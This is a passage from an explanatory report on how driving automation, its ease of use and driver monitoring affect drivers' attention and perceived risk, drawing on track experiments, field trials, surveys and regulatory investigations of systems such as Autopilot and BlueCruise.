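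The Czech results support only part of the explanation. People judged easier names to be less new, whether the names were original (−0.23) or newly invented (−0.20), but things that seemed more familiar did not reliably seem safer.

Applying these findings to cars is an inference. The students had only a name to judge by, whereas a driver who presses a button then sees how the car behaves. Drivers might still ask fewer questions about the limits of a system that feels familiar from the first press. But ratings of food additives are not evidence that a one-button start makes drivers careless, and the failed replications make them a weak reason to suspect it.

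### An experiment on simplicity alone

No experiment appears to have varied only the simplicity of a driving system. Tesla has changed how drivers switch Autopilot on, but it made other changes at the same time. The closest thing to such a test is the study that Novakazi and colleagues ran with the modified Volvo on a public highway in Gothenburg in 2022. They used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person does what the automation appears to do. Someone in the back seat drove the car while the 16 participants believed that a Level 3 system was driving.

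Each participant used two displays, one for each half of the route. One showed only the most relevant information, to avoid overwhelming the driver. The other had clearer cues about what the system could do and what the driver still had to do. Participants had also received a careful explanation of both systems beforehand. With both displays, they failed to do things they should have done, did things they should not have done, and lost track of which mode the car was in. Novakazi and colleagues traced much of this to ideas the drivers already had.

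That finding gives modest support to the view that expectations matter more than the interface. The researchers set out to show that misuse stems from drivers' preconceptions, and they say they did not include the two displays to compare how well they worked. With 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the displays. The displays also differed in ease of seeing, because one explained more than the other, but starting the systems took the same effort with both.

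A better experiment would give everyone the same Level 2 software, name, display and way of taking over, and vary only how drivers turn the system on. Half the drivers, chosen at random, would press one button. The rest would press a button, confirm on the screen and hold the button for two seconds. The system would have to stay on equally long in both groups, since drivers with the harder start might otherwise use it less and have less time to grow careless. Drivers would rate how easy the system was to use and how likely and how bad they thought a crash would be. A camera would record where they looked. Near the end, in a simulator, the car would drift towards a barrier, and the researchers would time each driver's response.

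Measuring all of this would test each step separately. If the one-press drivers saw less risk but watched the road just as closely, the lower perceived risk would not be reducing their attention. If they watched less closely but saw the same risk, ease of use would be reducing their attention in some other way, perhaps by making the system feel routine. A second version could keep the start the same and make the display clearer, to check whether that helps.

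The number of drivers the experiment needs depends on the size of the effect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Waytz and colleagues found with Iris, researchers would need about 70 drivers in each group. If the effect were as small as that of perceived ease on perceived risk in the Hungarian model, they would need more than 14,000 in each group, even if the one-press start raised perceived ease by a full standard deviation.

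## How attention falls when the driver only has to watch

Psychologists worried about people who only monitor machines long before carmakers sold cars that could steer themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial control rooms, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that engineers automate a job because they think the human operator is unreliable, and then leave the same operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But people struggle to keep watching a machine when little happens, and operators who rarely do the job by hand lose the skills they need in an emergency. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues apply this idea to cars. They argue that as automation improves, drivers pay less attention to the traffic and the system and become less able to take back control.

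Bainbridge relied partly on research from the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer tick around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. After about half an hour, they began to miss noticeably more of the jumps.

In a car, attention probably declines as follows. At first, the supervising driver watches the system closely. It holds the lane and keeps its distance, so every check finds nothing wrong. Checking takes effort and keeps the driver from other things, such as eating or reading a message, so they check less often. Nothing bad happens then either, which makes the checks seem unnecessary. Weeks later, the system fails to react to a stopped car while the driver is looking elsewhere, or the driver sees the car but waits for the system to brake.

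In a 2010 review of research on complacency, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it appears mainly when people have other tasks competing for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice does not cure it. They saw it as a way of dividing attention, not as laziness. Rarely checking a reliable system may not be a mistake. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that people are complacent only if they check less often than the system's failure rate warrants, and that even a perfect monitor will miss some failures. So a driver may judge the risk correctly and still be unready when the system fails.

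A second explanation does not depend on the driver's judgement. Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the work gets too light. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* notes that minds also wander on monotonous drives, and that the driver may not intend or notice it. If underload is the main cause, even a driver who thinks the system is dangerous could lose attention, and perceived risk would not be part of the causal chain.

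### Four weeks in a Volvo

The IIHS finding that drivers' attention falls within a month comes from a field trial it ran with MIT's AgeLab, which lent volunteers a 2017 Volvo S90 and filmed them driving it. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, requires hands on the wheel. IIHS published results for the first 10 Volvo drivers in 2020, then found errors in how its staff had coded the video. The corrected figures were higher.

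*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) extended the trial to 29 drivers around Boston. After about 90 minutes of training, each driver used the car as their own for four weeks. Analysts coded the video for visual-manual distraction, meaning anything that occupies the eyes and a hand, such as holding a phone, pressing buttons, eating or grooming. They analysed only driving above 25 mph on motorways and similar roads, about 139 hours in total. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the trial, so the researchers compared drivers from before the updates (group A), between them (group B) and after both (group C).

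| Share of time distracted (%) | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 |

For the first two weeks, drivers in groups A and B did fewer other things while using Pilot Assist than while driving manually. Then their distraction with the system on more than tripled. Drivers in group C, by contrast, were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist right from the start.

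The figures for groups A and B are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for a total of 1.0 hour and group B for 0.6 hours, so group B's 24.7 percent amounts to about nine minutes of eating, grooming and similar activities. Group A's rise in overall distraction was not statistically significant. Group B's rise was significant, but the odds of distraction could plausibly have increased by a factor of anywhere from 1.2 to 16.

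The figures for hands-off driving need similar care. According to IIHS's corrected summary, the first 10 drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. In the 2024 paper, however, the figure of about 17 compares the odds with Pilot Assist to the odds in manual driving during the last two weeks. The rise since the first two weeks is closer to tenfold. These drivers went from having both hands off the wheel 0.5 percent of the time to 6.2 percent. Drivers in Group B almost never let go of the wheel.

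Group C supplied most of the data, 26 hours with Pilot Assist on, and differed from groups A and B in three ways. The researchers had recruited people who did more motorway driving. The new software kept the steering working in more places and gave more insistent warnings to hold the wheel. The training stressed the system's benefits, whereas groups A and B had heard about its limits. Any of these differences could explain why group C was so relaxed so early. The favourable introduction resembles the one in the Munich experiment, where praise for a Level 3 car made people slower to take over.

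Two studies of Tesla drivers generally support the idea that attention falls when the driver only has to watch. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 people new to Autopilot who drove a Model 3 for a month. As the weeks passed, they looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around the car's attention reminders. An MIT study, which ScienceAlert describes, compared drivers' glances with and without Autopilot. In one set of glances, 22 percent lasted more than two seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4 percent with it off. Drivers were more likely to look at their mirrors and side windows when they were steering themselves.

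### Eyes on the road and no reaction

A driver can also fail while looking straight at the hazard. Victor and colleagues, all at Volvo, tested 106 people in three test-track experiments, and *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the 76 who took part in two of them. The researchers used the Wizard-of-Oz method to simulate a highly reliable Level 2 system. Participants were told, in written instructions or classroom training, that the system could miss objects in the lane and that they would have to step in.

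Seventy-six participants each followed another car at up to 70 km/h for 30 minutes without incident. The car ahead then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary object, either a car-shaped balloon or a garbage bag, about 60 metres and three seconds away. The participants' car neither braked nor warned them, and 21 of them (28 percent) hit the object.

Only one of the 76 participants looked away from the road in the last two seconds. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not reduce crashes either. Nine of the 30 who had to keep their hands on it crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who were free to let go. About a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, and none of them braked. Afterwards, 95 percent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

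All 21 drivers who crashed had high trust in the system, on a seven-point scale, and none of the 30 people with low or middling trust crashed. Drivers with low trust typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching the object and drivers with high trust 1.1 seconds before, a difference of about 16 metres at that speed. These results may overstate the support for the idea that drivers are less on guard when they perceive less risk, because the researchers asked about trust after the event. They asked how far participants had trusted the automation to handle that particular conflict, and someone who had just driven into a balloon car without steering had an obvious reason to report complete trust. Pipkorn and colleagues accept that the link with trust may not be causal.

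Behaviour before the crash is better evidence because the crash could not have influenced it. About 70 percent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the uneventful half hour. So they were already less alert, and when they looked up at the object, they still had to work out that the car would not deal with it.

Drivers on a real road would have no more time than those on the Volvo track. In Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits*, NASA psychologist Stephen Casner said that when something appears in front of a car, "you have one second". For example, a driver who needs 7 seconds to notice a problem, understand it and respond would travel about 194 metres in that time at 100 km/h. If a car ahead swerved and revealed an obstacle three seconds away, as on the track, the obstacle would be only 83 metres away, and the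 driver would hit it four seconds before they were ready.

For a fallback-ready user, 7 seconds might be enough if the system requests a takeover early. The Level 3 simulator in *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation* gave people 45 seconds to take over at the planned end of the automated stretch and 8 seconds after an unexpected event such as the loss of a sensor. At 100 km/h, a car covers 222 metres in 8 seconds, which would leave the driver in the illustration 28 metres to spare. A fallback-ready user has to stay awake and able to respond. Reading does not impair this much, but falling asleep does. The alarm also prevents the confusion that caught the Volvo drivers by making clear that the car will not act, but it works only if the system detects its own failure.

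### Do drivers who feel safe watch less?

The trials recorded what drivers did but not how risky they thought it was at the time. Surveys of owners cover both. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 604 Americans who regularly used Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan and Infiniti's ProPILOT Assist or Tesla's Autopilot. Asked whether they had ever felt comfortable letting the car drive itself while they weren't watching the road, 53 percent of Super Cruise users said yes, as did 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of ProPILOT Assist users. Most of those who said yes were referring to free-flowing motorway traffic.

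The answers about particular activities follow the same order, both for what users thought safe and for what they did. With the system on, 60 percent of Super Cruise users, 32 percent of Autopilot users and 14 percent of ProPILOT Assist users thought it safe to text. The shares who said they texted at least sometimes were 49, 44 and 19 percent. Super Cruise, the only hands-free system of the three, had the most relaxed users, even though its name had sounded the most modest to respondents in the 2018 telephone survey.

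People who see less risk therefore tend to do more of the things that take their eyes off the road. But recognising the danger does little to stop drivers using their phones, with or without automation. The Autopilot figures imply that at least 12 percent of its users text with the system on without thinking it safe. With the system off, only 3 percent thought texting was safe, but 18 percent did it.

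Some answers can't be right. Six percent of Autopilot users claimed to sleep at least sometimes while driving with the system *off*, so a few people were probably joking or clicking at random. The owners of the three cars differed in age, and the researchers reached 90 percent of the Super Cruise group by telephone but only a third of the Autopilot group. They also excluded people who had the system but hardly ever used it, who may be the most afraid of it.

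For *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021) surveyed drivers online and received 1,137 usable responses. Eighty-seven percent agreed that they felt safe most of the time with the system on, and 88 percent that they monitored it most of the time. Yet more of them reported texting, eating and looking at the landscape with the system on than when driving manually. Both sets of answers may be honest, since a driver can watch the road most of the time and still send a message now and then. However, the respondents were mostly enthusiasts from owners' clubs and online forums, plus Toyota employees, and people are poor judges of their own lapses.

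Nordhoff and Hagenzieker's interviews with Tesla users show that being less on guard can feel reasonable to the driver. Ninety percent of the users knew that Autopilot is a hands-on feature. One thought its motorway mistakes were slow enough that they could grab the wheel in time, and held it only "to appease the system". Others thought the automation made them more attentive. They said they felt less burdened and noticed more of what was happening around the car, and one who described being bored said that it left more time to think about the surroundings. The bear experiment, in which experienced Level 2 drivers noticed more with the system on, suggests that some of them may be right.

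### The MIT finding that Autopilot drivers stay alert

A much larger study of real driving, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), found no loss of vigilance. Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations" among them. In *MIT Study*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, Rei used a slightly lower count and reported that drivers acted before the trouble developed in 90.6 percent of these situations and responded promptly in another 4.5 percent. The rest were unclassified, and no driver responded late or missed one.

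The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* argued that the study fell well short of showing that worries about Autopilot were unfounded. One problem is that the researchers started from the moments when Autopilot switched off. If a driver overlooked a hazard and the car happened to get past it, Autopilot would have stayed on and the moment would never have entered the data. So the study can show that drivers who took over did it in good time, but not how often a driver should have taken over and didn't.

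How often drivers meet trouble also matters. The drivers covered 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them (34.8 percent) on Autopilot, and met an average of one tricky situation every 13 miles on Autopilot. A driver on an hour's motorway journey would have met about five, which is good reason to keep watching. The Volvo participants had 30 minutes in which nothing happened. Both results fit the theory of complacency, which predicts that people pay less attention to a system that rarely needs their help. The MIT result is therefore encouraging about the Autopilot of that time, but it is weak evidence about more reliable systems.

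Driving 112,500 miles is also too little to show much about deaths. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven in the US, so a system could be several times as deadly as ordinary driving and still cause no fatal crash over that distance.

### When a better system misses more

A large gain in reliability does not always outweigh a loss of attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supervised system fails dangerously once every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 5 percent of the failures. Over 100,000 miles, the driver misses 5 of 100 failures. Engineers then make the system ten times as reliable, and the driver, who has seen almost nothing go wrong, misses 60 percent. Over the same distance, the driver now misses 6 of 10 failures, so the more reliable system is slightly more dangerous.

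In this example, the improved system is safer as long as the driver misses fewer than half of its failures. If drivers missed 28 percent, the share who crashed on the Volvo track, 2.8 failures would get through, fewer than before. Once the system fails less than once every 20,000 miles, fewer than 5 failures get through even if the driver never looks up. Bainbridge's irony therefore causes harm only with systems that are good enough for drivers to stop paying attention but not good enough to work without a driver.

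In 2024, Ian Reagan of IIHS and colleagues still called the net effect of partial automation on safety unclear. Reagan had said in 2020 that investigators named driver disengagement as a major factor in every fatal partial-automation crash whose investigation he had seen. But investigators only see crashes, so their files would not include an attentive driver who caught the same error. According to IIHS, field tests suggested that adaptive cruise control had safety benefits of its own, but neither those tests nor insurance claims showed a similar gain from adding lane centring. Inattention might be cancelling out the help with steering, or that help might have been small to begin with. Reagan and colleagues also point out that eating a sandwich with lane centring on should, all else being equal, be safer than eating it without.

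### Ease, reliability and boredom

None of these studies measured ease of use, so they offer only indirect evidence of its effect on attention. The clearest experimental evidence concerns reliability. In 1993, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Everyone used the same controls. People whose system stayed equally reliable throughout missed far more of its failures than people whose system alternated between high and low reliability. When monitoring the gauges was their only job, people caught nearly all the failures.

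The Tesla interviews are consistent with this. Ninety-three percent of the interviewees trusted Autopilot and only 42 percent trusted the test version of Full Self-Driving, although most used both in the same car. Tesla had warned them by email that the test version might do the wrong thing at the worst time, so the software's behaviour may not explain the whole gap. Failures that a driver can feel seem to restore some caution, at least for a while. One Tesla driver in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* stopped using the system for about a month after the car braked from 80 to 40 mph for no reason on a clear road.

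The evidence for boredom is more mixed. Reagan and colleagues cite a study by McDonnell and others that measured drivers' workload before and after six weeks with partial automation. After six weeks, workload was higher with the system on than in manual driving, perhaps because watching a machine is tiring. If supervising a car were simply too little work, it should have been lower. Workload with the system on did fall between the first test and the last, but only on the simpler motorway, where there was least to see. Group A in the Volvo trial was also less distracted with adaptive cruise control alone than when driving manually, so giving drivers less to do does not always reduce their attention.

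Ease of use is the weakest explanation for the fall in attention. Drivers in the Volvo trial had shown a researcher that they could work Pilot Assist before they took the car home, and they used the same controls in the fourth week as in the first, though practice may have made those controls feel easier. On the test track, all 76 participants had the same simple task, and 55 of them still avoided the object. In 2018, an Uber test SUV killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself, and its backup driver had been watching television on her phone, according to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*. Her job was to supervise the vehicle, so she wasn't using the automation for convenience.

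Super Cruise is the hardest case to classify because letting go of the wheel makes the system easier both to use and to supervise. Its users were the most relaxed in the survey by Mueller and colleagues, and they were also the least likely to have had a hand on the wheel the last time the car surprised them (53 percent, against 76 or 77 for the other two systems). If hands-free driving counts as ease of use, then ease of use probably does make drivers less vigilant. A simple start button is different because the driver presses it once and may then watch an empty motorway for an hour. A more awkward button would leave the driver with just as little to do during that hour.

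## Making the system more demanding on purpose

Carmakers that want drivers to stay involved have mostly added effort during the journey rather than making the system harder to turn on. The car repeatedly checks that the driver is supervising, gives a warning if the driver seems not to be, and may disable the feature if the driver ignores the warnings. If ease of use makes drivers less cautious, this added effort should make them more cautious.

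The test is imperfect because an alert can work without changing perceived risk. A driver who looks up to stop a chime may still think the road is as safe as before. If alerts improve attention, we can conclude that drivers respond to effort, but not that ease of use had made them careless by making the car seem safe.

### How a car checks on its driver

The older method uses a sensor to measure torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. Hands resting on the wheel turn it slightly, and if the sensor detects no torque for long enough, the car gives a warning. Torque is a poor measure of attention because a driver can grip the wheel firmly without watching the road, and a driver who is watching the road may get a warning for holding the wheel too lightly.

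Newer cars add a small camera that faces the driver. Software uses the image to estimate where the driver's head and eyes are pointing, and classifies the driver as looking at the road or away from it. This comes closer to measuring attention, but a camera cannot show whether the driver has taken in what is in front of them.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, describes how Ford's BlueCruise monitors drivers in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026). In its hands-required mode, BlueCruise checks both steering torque and gaze, and shows a visual alert after 15 seconds without steering input. In its hands-free mode, it checks only gaze. A driver who looks away continuously for 5 seconds gets a first alert. If that alert is only visual and the driver still doesn't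 look back, a stronger one follows 3 seconds later. At 75 mph, the car travels about 168 metres between the driver looking away and the first alert, and about 268 metres before the second.

Some systems then slow the car to a stop if the driver does not respond. A lock-out disables the feature for the rest of the trip or longer, so the driver has to steer. Limits on where a system runs also leave more of the driving to the driver. BlueCruise, for example, offers its hands-free mode only on mapped motorways and up to 80 mph. Such limits can reduce harm even if drivers pay no more attention, because they keep the system away from junctions and cross traffic that it may handle badly.

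BlueCruise is also fairly demanding to start. The driver has to be looking ahead and applying some force to the wheel, and the car has to be centred between visible lane markings. The drivers in the two fatal crashes that NTSB investigated must have met these conditions, but both were distracted later.

### The Autopilot investigation

The largest body of evidence about weak monitoring comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. In August 2021 it began investigating 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. It upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA22-002) in June 2022 and closed the case on 25 April 2024.

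NHTSA staff reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023, according to the agency's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). They set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was unrelated to the inquiry. The other 467 fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In 145, the car left the road after losing grip, for example in the wet. In 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automated steering.

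The 211 frontal crashes included 13 fatal ones, in which 14 people died. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible in 109 of the 211 crashes. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes and for at least 10 seconds in 19. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents where investigators could reconstruct what the driver did, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

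These drivers had met Tesla's monitoring requirements at the time. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined weak driver monitoring with a system that put few restrictions on its use, and called the company an outlier among makers of Level 2 cars.

The closing summary also comes closer than any other official finding to making the claim about ease. NHTSA wrote that Autopilot "invited greater driver confidence" through its strong control of the car and its "ease of engagement", meaning how easily drivers could switch it on. NHTSA based that judgement on comparisons with rival systems and staff evaluations of the cars. The finding cannot show how much ease contributed, because NHTSA did not publish a measure of drivers' confidence and credited both ease and the strength of the steering.

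NHTSA could not work out a reliable crash rate either, because Tesla's cars mostly report only crashes in which devices such as airbags have fired, and airbags deploy in 18 percent of the crashes that US police record. The agency therefore relied on the circumstances of each crash. Many drivers had time to act but failed to, though these cases don't show how often Autopilot drivers fail in general.

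### A recall that made the system simpler to start

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023 (recall 23V-838). It wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but was acting to settle the matter. The remedy, an over-the-air software update, added checks and penalties, but Tesla also listed "simplifying engagement and disengagement of Autosteer", its lane-centring feature, among the changes.

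NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) breaks the remedy into five parts.

| Change | Effect on the driver |
|---|---|
| Option to start Autopilot with one pull instead of two | Less effort to start, and a clearer sign when the steering has stopped |
| Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs off the motorway | More effort |
| Closer monitoring just after Autopilot comes on | More effort |
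| One-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on the cabin camera | Loss of the feature after repeated lapses |
| Larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y | Warnings easier to see |

The single-pull setting was meant to address the 111 crashes in which drivers had accidentally switched off Autosteer. With the two-pull setting, the first pull turned on cruise control and the second added Autosteer. If the driver then turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer stopped but cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. In one set of 55 such crashes, 43 happened less than 5 seconds after Autosteer stopped. With the single-pull setting, the same movement of the wheel stops both, and the car slows enough for the driver to notice.

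The recall therefore made the system easier to switch on so that drivers could tell more easily when it was off. NHTSA objected that cars already on the road kept the old setting unless the owner found the new one in a menu, and that drivers could switch back, even while driving. It did not object to the simplicity, but it asked Tesla to explain how the single pull addressed the defect and how the company had tested it with people. NHTSA had named ease of engagement as a source of overconfidence and then complained that too few drivers would get the easier version. These positions are consistent if how drivers switch the system on matters less than what the car does afterward.

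On the day it closed EA22-002, NHTSA opened a follow-up, RQ24009, to find out whether the remedy had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars, none with a recorded injury. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental switch-off. In a test condition where the car could not use its cabin camera, the agency's engineers also found no change in when the warnings began.

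The 20 crashes happened in a little over four months, about four or five a month. In the last year of the original investigation, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types, about 18 a month. The drop is encouraging, but the later count was preliminary, some cars got the update later than others, and neither figure is adjusted for miles driven.

NHTSA does not appear to have published a result for RQ24009 by late 2026. Tesla had installed the remedy on 2,007,492 cars, almost 99 percent of those recalled, by the end of 2025 (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026). More recent crash counts don't settle the question either. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. That total covers both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and without the mileage, readers cannot tell whether driving with these systems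 became more dangerous or just more common.

### How drivers adapt to reminders

In the IIHS study, 14 people new to Autopilot drove about 12,000 miles with the system on over four weeks and set off 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so many warnings went to people who were already doing what Tesla asked. Only 72 warnings, less than 2 percent, escalated because the driver was slow to respond, and escalations fell by almost two-thirds after the first week.

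That fall is weak evidence that the reminders taught people to supervise properly, because the same drivers were increasingly looking away and letting go of the wheel around each reminder. They had apparently learned how long they had before the next alert and how to respond to it. IIHS had no comparison group driving without reminders, so these drivers may still have been more attentive than they would have been without them.

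A crash in San Antonio in February 2024 shows what this adaptation can look like. A Ford in hands-free mode, travelling at about 75 mph at night, hit a Honda standing in the middle lane and killed the Honda's driver. The monitor had alerted the Ford's driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. In the last 5 seconds he alternated between looking at the central screen (for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and at the road (for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds). Each glance at the road restarted the monitor's 5-second countdown, so no further alert came. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

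In the second crash, in Philadelphia a week later, the camera data showed the driver looking towards the windscreen for the whole of the last 5 seconds. She had been drinking and was probably using her phone, and her car hit two stopped vehicles at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, killing two people. Ford had not designed the monitor to detect impairment. According to KVIA, Ford said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The monitors in both cars apparently worked as Ford intended, which suggests that the problem was their design.

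Some drivers learn to satisfy the driver-monitoring system without being attentive at all. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports on 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas.

### Stricter ratings and rules

IIHS published its first ratings of partial-automation safeguards in March 2024. Of the 14 systems it tested, it rated one acceptable (on the Lexus LS), two marginal (General Motors' Super Cruise and one of Nissan's two systems) and 11 poor. The poor systems included BlueCruise, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, though IIHS tested Tesla software from before the recall.

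For a good rating from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a system has to monitor the driver's gaze and hands. If the driver stops paying attention, it must give two kinds of alert, such as a picture and a sound, within 15 seconds. By 20 seconds it must add a third kind or start slowing the car. Drivers who still don't respond should lose the feature for the rest of the trip. IIHS also marks down systems that work with automatic emergency braking switched off, which BlueCruise allowed in both fatal crashes. The ratings are based on a system's design, and IIHS has not shown that drivers of better-rated cars crash less.

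Europe has set tighter limits. Under UN Regulation 171, which EU countries have applied to Level 2 systems since 2024, the car must warn a driver who has looked away for 5 seconds, and escalate if that fails. EU safety law also requires distraction warnings in every new car from July 2026, with or without automation. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who looks down towards their lap for 3.5 seconds. NTSB notes that Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives cars safety star ratings, requires a monitor to recognise repeated short glances before a car can earn its top rating. The San Antonio car had no such function.

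In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard that would require Level 2 cars to monitor drivers' hands and gaze, with a planned start in January 2027. The United States has no federal standard for driver monitoring, and the NTSB has urged NHTSA to write one.

### Drivers who switch off the nagging

Stricter monitoring means more alerts, and drivers can respond by not using the system. When IIHS staff checked 184 Hondas at dealerships for a study published in 2016, about a third had lane departure warning on, while nearly all had forward collision warning on. The lane warning went off far more often, which seems to be why fewer drivers kept it on.

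This objection is weaker for Level 2 systems than for crash warnings. A driver who stops using an annoying Level 2 system has to steer again, which at least restores the work that kept their attention on the road. They also lose little, because lane centring has no clearly demonstrated safety benefit. They would be worse off only if they also switched off a feature that does improve safety, such as automatic emergency braking.

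The objection is stronger when people are choosing which car to buy. A carmaker that adds strict monitoring risks losing buyers to one that doesn't, so regulators have good reason to set the same minimum monitoring standard for all carmakers.

Lock-outs are harder to ignore than chimes, but they may not make drivers more cautious. In the 2021 IIHS survey of owners, roughly 40 percent of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said the system had shut off and would not restart. These users were also the most relaxed in the survey. The survey cannot show how they would have felt without the lock-outs, but nothing in it suggests that losing the feature frightened them.

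### Eyes on the road, and then what

Victor and colleagues' experiments in modified Volvos give the most direct evidence, because they recorded both how drivers responded to reminders and what happened afterwards. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 participants still drove into an obstacle while looking at it.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised NHTSA, gave Fortune (2024) the same explanation, saying that a driver can face the road and still "be a million miles away in your head". She argues that no monitor can force a person to think about the traffic. The Volvo drivers suggest a further problem, because many of them were looking at the obstacle and waiting for the car to deal with it.

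Alerts based on gaze cannot correct a driver's expectation that the car will brake. Ford had designed the cruise control of the car in the San Antonio crash not to slow for stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph, because false detections at that speed could make it brake for signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. A driver watching the stopped Honda could have lost seconds waiting for the car to brake. Steering assistance that keeps the driver's hands involved might do more to prevent this delay than another warning.

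Getting drivers to look still helps a good deal, because a driver who isn't looking has almost no chance of avoiding a crash. In the 59 Autopilot crashes where the hazard had been visible for at least 5 seconds, suppose alerts had brought the drivers' eyes back to the road in time. If they had then failed as often as the drivers in the Volvo track test, about 16 would still have crashed and about 43 would not. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every driver looked up and kept looking, which the Ford driver in San Antonio did not. It also uses the failure rate from a test at 70 km/h, which is slower than most motorway driving, though drivers in the test had only about three seconds to react.

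On this evidence, deliberately making the system more demanding reliably restores the outward signs of attention and probably makes some drivers readier to act. It has less effect on drivers who trust the car most, because reminders to look ahead give them no reason to trust it less.

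## Why a ride without control feels riskier

Drivers who supervise an automated car tend to relax too much, so carmakers add reminders to correct that. Passengers in a car without a steering wheel have nothing to supervise and hardly anything to learn, yet many people say they would be nervous in one. Psychologists studied this kind of unease long before driverless taxis existed and found that people judge a risk partly by how much control they have over it.

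### Chosen risks and imposed ones

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the deaths per hour that Americans tolerated from various activities with the benefits of those activities. He concluded that, for similar benefits, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from things they choose to do, such as skiing, as from things others impose on them, such as the electricity supply. A skier can judge the slope and decide to stop, while someone living near a power station depends on other people's decisions.

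Starr inferred which risks people find acceptable from the risks their society puts up with, although people also put up with hazards they have not heard of or cannot get rid of. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked volunteers to rate 30 activities and technologies on qualities such as whether people face the risk by choice, how far they can control it and how new it is. The ratings fell into two clusters, which Slovic described in a 1987 article in *Science*. One was dread, which is high for risks that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and the other was unknown risk, which covers risks that seem new, hard to observe or poorly understood. Slovic argued that choice is one of several qualities that make a risk tolerable, along with control and familiarity. When researchers repeated the 1978 study almost 40 years later, the overall pattern had hardly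 changed, but dread had more influence, and lack of choice and control contributed more to it.

People choose to ride in a driverless taxi, so the risk is voluntary in Starr's terms. Once the car is moving, however, they cannot steer or brake, which adds to dread, and the technology is also unfamiliar. Being unable to steer cannot fully explain why the ride feels riskier, because passengers in ordinary taxis can't steer either. But those passengers can ask the driver to slow down, and they know that the driver would be hurt in a crash too.

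### The illusion of control

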